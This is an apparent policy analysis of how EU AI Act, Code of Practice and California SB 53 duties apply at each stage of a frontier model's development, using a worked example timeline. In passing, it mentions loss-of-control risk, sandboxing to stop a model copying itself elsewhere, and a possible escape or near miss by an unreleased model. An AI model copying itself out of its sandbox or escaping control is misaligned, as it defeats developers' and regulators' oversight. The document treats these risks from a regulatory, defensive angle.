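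API customers usually have better records, because they request a model by an exact name. Google Cloud, for instance, lists an identifier and a release date for each version of Grok 4.20. If a model is offered under a code name, these records don't identify it until someone reveals which model it was. When a model's weights are released, the date of the first public upload is normally clear, although the weights may have leaked or been given privately to one customer before then.

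A developer can also end access in one channel and leave it open in another. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February but leave the API unchanged for the time being, so businesses could keep selling products built on the model. Grok 4.5 was available through OpenRouter, Cloudflare, Databricks and other gateways within a week of its launch. SpaceXAI controlled the model and could still cut them all off, but many more customers would notice than if it had offered the model only in its own app.

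Developers often plan to withdraw a hosted preview. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview in February 2025, and by the time it launched GPT-4.1 in April, it had scheduled GPT-4.5 for removal, as *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives* reports. The label "preview" can therefore be accurate for a hosted model. The developer can also add a filter or retrain the model when users find a problem, and everyone gets the correction at once.

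Ending access does not undo what people have already done with a model. Code it wrote stays in their products, and text it produced stays online, where developers may collect it to train later models. Mowshowitz believes the Indian test had permanent effects of this kind, because it put the idea of "Sydney", the Bing chatbot's code name, into training data. That is possible, but the February 2023 launch reached far more people and probably contributed much more of the text about Sydney.

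Withdrawing a model does not cancel a duty that has already begun. A company that launches a beta in California without publishing a transparency report has still missed the deadline, even if it closes the beta a week later. A court might impose a smaller penalty because the beta was short.

A developer can't withdraw a preview model once people have downloaded its weights, even if the preview label implies that the release is temporary. It can publish an improved version and ask people to switch, but someone who wants the preview because its safeguards are weaker can keep it indefinitely. Google delayed its model card on the grounds that the release was only experimental. That reason would be much less convincing for a model with downloadable weights.

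## Which duties begin at which stage

Suppose an American developer is planning its next model. It has more than $500 million in revenue and a team of engineers in Dublin, it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and it already sells older models in Europe. The new model will come from a new pre-training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. That is above both the EU's threshold for systemic risk (10^25) and California's for frontier models (10^26). The company's schedule is as follows:

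- **4 January:** managers approve the training plan
- **1 February:** training starts
- **3 May:** engineers in San Francisco and Dublin start using the model in a coding agent
- **1 June:** outside evaluators get access
- **1 July:** fifty selected customers get access, some of them in Germany
- **1 September:** the company opens a public API
- **1 December:** it publishes the weights

Most of the detailed EU rules are in one chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. For companies that have signed the Code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it.

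### Planning the run

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once a model meets the compute threshold for systemic risk or the provider knows that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, since they already have to reserve computing power in advance. This company's notice is therefore due by 18 January, two weeks before training starts.

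In the notice, the company gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains its method. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. The company has to count the computation it uses to generate private training data, even data it later discards, but not evaluations or exploratory research. It can also argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the company sends no notice, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the company.

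Under the Code, the company has four weeks from the notice to approve its safety framework. If it notifies on 18 January, the framework is due by 15 February, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The company already has a framework for its older models, so it would check whether it still fits. The same document could largely meet California's requirements too. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53.

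California requires no notice of a training run. As a large developer, the company should already have published its framework there.

### Training

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission expects this work to continue throughout the model's lifecycle, which in its view begins with the large pre-training run.

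The Code has two levels of assessment. The lighter level consists of quick tests, often automated, at points the company chooses and justifies in its framework. It could test every month, for example, or each time the training compute doubles, more people get access or the model gains new tools. A full assessment has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
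2. Analyse each risk, using model evaluations and other evidence.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The company must complete a full assessment before it places the model on the market, and another whenever it has good reason to think its earlier justification no longer holds.

Security duties also apply during training. The company has to keep track of every copy of the unreleased weights, limit who can access them and use sandboxes to stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. These duties last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so they apply even when nobody is using the model.

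If the model causes a serious incident, the first report to the AI Office is due within:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The five-day category includes cyberattacks and theft of the weights, so it fits a break-in like the one at Hugging Face better than the four harms in Article 3(49) do. The European Commission also reads the reporting duty in Article 55 itself as covering such breaches, so a company can't avoid the duty by declining to sign the Code. California's rules on critical safety incidents also apply during training, but they probably wouldn't cover that kind of break-in.

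### First internal use

Signatories of the Code promise to continue developing, supplying or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. The glossary defines use as use by the signatory "or other actors", so it includes use by staff. The company therefore has to decide before 3 May that the model's systemic risks are acceptable for use by its engineers.

It is unclear how thorough that decision has to be. The better reading is that the company needs some reasoned decision at each stage, based on the evidence it has by then. The company might argue instead that the promise has no effect until 1 July, because deciding whether risks are acceptable is the third step of a full assessment, which it has to finish only by that date. But most of the development is over by 1 July, so on that reading a promise about proceeding with development would achieve very little.

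If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company has to fix the problem before proceeding. The steps the Code lists are keeping the model off the market, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. It doesn't specifically mention pausing training or ending staff access, although the general promise would sometimes require both.

The Dublin engineers' use of the agent also creates a legal risk. If a court accepts that building a model into an internal system can place it on the market, the company placed this one on the market on 3 May, and all the deadlines tied to release fall two months earlier. The company could avoid this risk by keeping the agent out of Dublin until July.

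In California, the company reviews its safeguards if staff will use the model extensively, and it covers any risk assessment in its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services.

### Outside evaluators

Giving evaluators access on 1 June does not count as deploying the model in California, and probably does not count as placing it on the market in the EU. But under the Code, the company generally has to use independent evaluators before release. It can do without them if the new model is no more capable or risky than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

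The Code gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, so 1 June leaves only a day or two to spare. Its example of a proper search for evaluators is a public call open for another 20 business days. If the company has not yet found evaluators, it should begin its search by early May, about when its engineers start using the model.

### Selected customers and the Model Report

On 1 July the company deploys the model under California's definition, and because some of the customers are in Germany, it also places the model on the EU market. It has to publish California's transparency report by that day and give the AI Office its Model Report, without redactions unless national security law requires them.

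If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full Model Report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) later. It must still send an interim version without delay that explains why it judged the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape.

The full report describes how the company built the model, how the model should behave and which versions are on the market or in use. It explains why the risks are acceptable, what would make that judgement wrong and who took part in the decision. The company must also include its evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must describe its safeguards and their limitations, and include any available reports from outside evaluators.

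The report must also cover the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". If engineers have been using the model since May to write training code or monitor other models, the AI Office should learn about it from this report. The company also has to outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI to do so, and how its more advanced models may differ from current ones. Pistillo reads these passages as a hint that the Code's drafters had internal use for AI research in mind. These requirements are the nearest EU equivalent to California's confidential summaries, but in this example the AI Office gets the information two months after the work began.

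The public may see much less of the Model Report than of California's transparency report, because the Code requires the company to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Public API and downloadable weights

Opening the API on 1 September does not place the model on the market a second time. But the company has to update its Model Report if wider use materially undermines its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report every six months anyway, so the next update would be due around 1 January.

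If further training of the September version undermines the earlier justification, the company has to finish a new full assessment and update the report before releasing that version. This requirement closes much of the gap left by the Commission treating later versions as the same model.

Publishing the weights on 1 December calls for another decision on whether the risks are acceptable. The Code requires safeguards that suit the way a company releases its model, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the safeguards away. The explicit rule about updating the report beforehand covers changes to the model, and here only the access changes. A careful company would still update the report before publishing, since it can't take the weights back. Once the weights are public, the security duties end, but the duties to assess risk and report incidents continue.

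| Stage | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, 4 January | Notice to the Commission by 18 January; framework approved within four weeks of the notice and sent to the AI Office within five business days | Published framework already in place; no notice |
| Training, from 1 February | Regular light tests, security and a decision that the risks are acceptable; incident reports to the AI Office in 2 to 15 days | Security under the framework; incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services in 15 days, or to an appropriate authority in 24 hours if life is in danger |
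| Internal use, 3 May | Decision that the risks of use are acceptable; Model Report already due if use in Dublin places the model on the market | Review if use is extensive; summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within three months |
| Evaluators, 1 June | Independent evaluation, normally for at least 20 business days | No transparency report |
| Fifty customers, 1 July | Full assessment before access; Model Report to the AI Office by 1 July, or an interim version with the rest within 15 business days | Transparency report published by 1 July |
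| Public API, 1 September | Updated Model Report if the justification has weakened, and generally every six months | New report only for a new or substantially modified model |
| Weights, 1 December | New decision on risk; probably an updated Model Report; security duties end | New report only for a new or substantially modified model |

### Why EU duties start before release

The EU duties in this example begin in January, which is hard to explain because they apply to providers, and a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market. The early start is even harder to explain because the Act excludes models and work still in development.

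One solution is to apply the duties retroactively. The company would have no duties until 1 July, when it would become the model's provider and have to show that it sent the notice on time and managed the risks during training. The other solution is to bind the company from January because it intends to release the model.

The difference matters if the company abandons the model. Suppose it misses the notification deadline and drops the model in June, before any customer has used it, and that its staff's use did not count as placing the model on the market. The company has broken no rule under the backward-looking reading, but under the forward-looking reading it broke one in January, and the Commission could have acted while the model was still in training.

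The forward-looking reading is stronger for the notice, because Article 52 expressly covers a model that "will" meet the threshold, and a notice that could wait until release would give little warning. The European Commission takes this view. When the duties took effect in August 2025, it expected notices within two weeks even from companies that were only planning to train such a model, if they meant to place it on the market. The case is weaker for the continuous duties in Article 55, because the clearest references to the whole lifecycle are in the Act's recitals and the Commission's guidelines. A court might well apply those duties only in hindsight.

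Signing the Code probably doesn't create duties for models still in development. The signatories' commitments mention development and use, but the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, which exclude those models. The Commission may disagree, since its spokesman suggested in April 2026 that Anthropic's commitment to the Code covered services that might never be offered in Europe.

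The AI Office has had little need to use its formal powers. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office talks to companies first and uses those powers when talks are not enough.

### If no outsider ever gets the model

Pistillo warns against confusing these early duties with the question of whether the Act covers internal use. The duties concern a model that the Act will cover anyway. If the company never offers its model to an outsider, it is uncertain whether the Act covers it.

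Suppose the company cancels the last four stages of its plan, including the outside evaluation, and lets only its engineers in San Francisco and Dublin use the model.

These duties remain certain:

- In California, the company must follow its framework on internal use and the security of its weights, send summaries of its risk assessments and report critical safety incidents.
- In the EU, it must keep the Model Reports for its older models up to date. They have to outline how its more advanced models may differ from current ones. An escape or near miss involving the unreleased model could also require an update, if the two models are similar enough for the incident to cast doubt on the older model's safety.

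These are disputed, because they depend on whether use in Dublin places the new model on the market:

- the notice to the Commission
- continuous risk assessment, security and the decision to proceed
- a Model Report for the new model, which would be due on 3 May
- incident reports to the AI Office about the new model

These vanish:

- California's transparency report
- in practice, EU duties that depend on customers, such as giving documentation to companies that build on the model

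The disputed duties matter most for safety, because they would require the company to examine this particular model. Pistillo notes that if the Act covers internal models, signatories will have to evaluate them for the ability to automate AI research. California requires such an evaluation only if the company has committed to one in its own framework.

If the company also keeps the agent and its output out of the Union, the disputed duties probably disappear too.

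### A smaller developer outside the EU

Now suppose the developer is a start-up with $20 million in revenue, plenty of investors' money and no staff or users in the EU. It trains a model of the same size.

If the developer releases the model in the United States, it has to publish California's basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. It does not need a framework, assessments of catastrophic risk or summaries of internal use. It has no EU duties for the model unless another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, and it can guard against that by clearly excluding that market.

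If the start-up never releases the model, only California's duty to report incidents remains. The company could use the model to build a more powerful successor without having to give a regulator an assessment of either model. Revenue is a poor measure of risk here, because a company that puts all its effort into research may have little to sell.

A start-up that wants European customers gets much less relief. The EU's compute threshold and the Code's main deadlines are the same for every developer, though small companies can give less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had expected only 5 to 15 providers to be covered. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the compute threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

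### Uses that escape

Several kinds of use escape some or all of the main duties:

- Staff use of a model from a new pre-training run, if it happens only outside the Union, probably escapes the EU's duties for models. In California, a large developer has to assess it only as its own framework provides, and a smaller one does not have to assess it.
- Staff use that a large developer does not consider "extensive" escapes the review in California.
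- Evaluation by staff or chosen outsiders does not trigger California's transparency report, and the EU usually treats it as testing before release. An accident during the evaluation may still be reportable.
- Publishing a proof or other result from an unreleased model does not deploy the model in California or place it on the EU market.
- Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations come under the EU's systemic-risk rules but escape SB 53. Below 10^25, a model usually escapes both, though the Commission can still designate it as having systemic risk.
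- A distilled model may fall below the EU threshold even if its parent was far above it. The Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the parent.
- A model supplied under a secret federal contract can escape California's transparency report, and the EU's Act excludes systems used exclusively for defence or national security.
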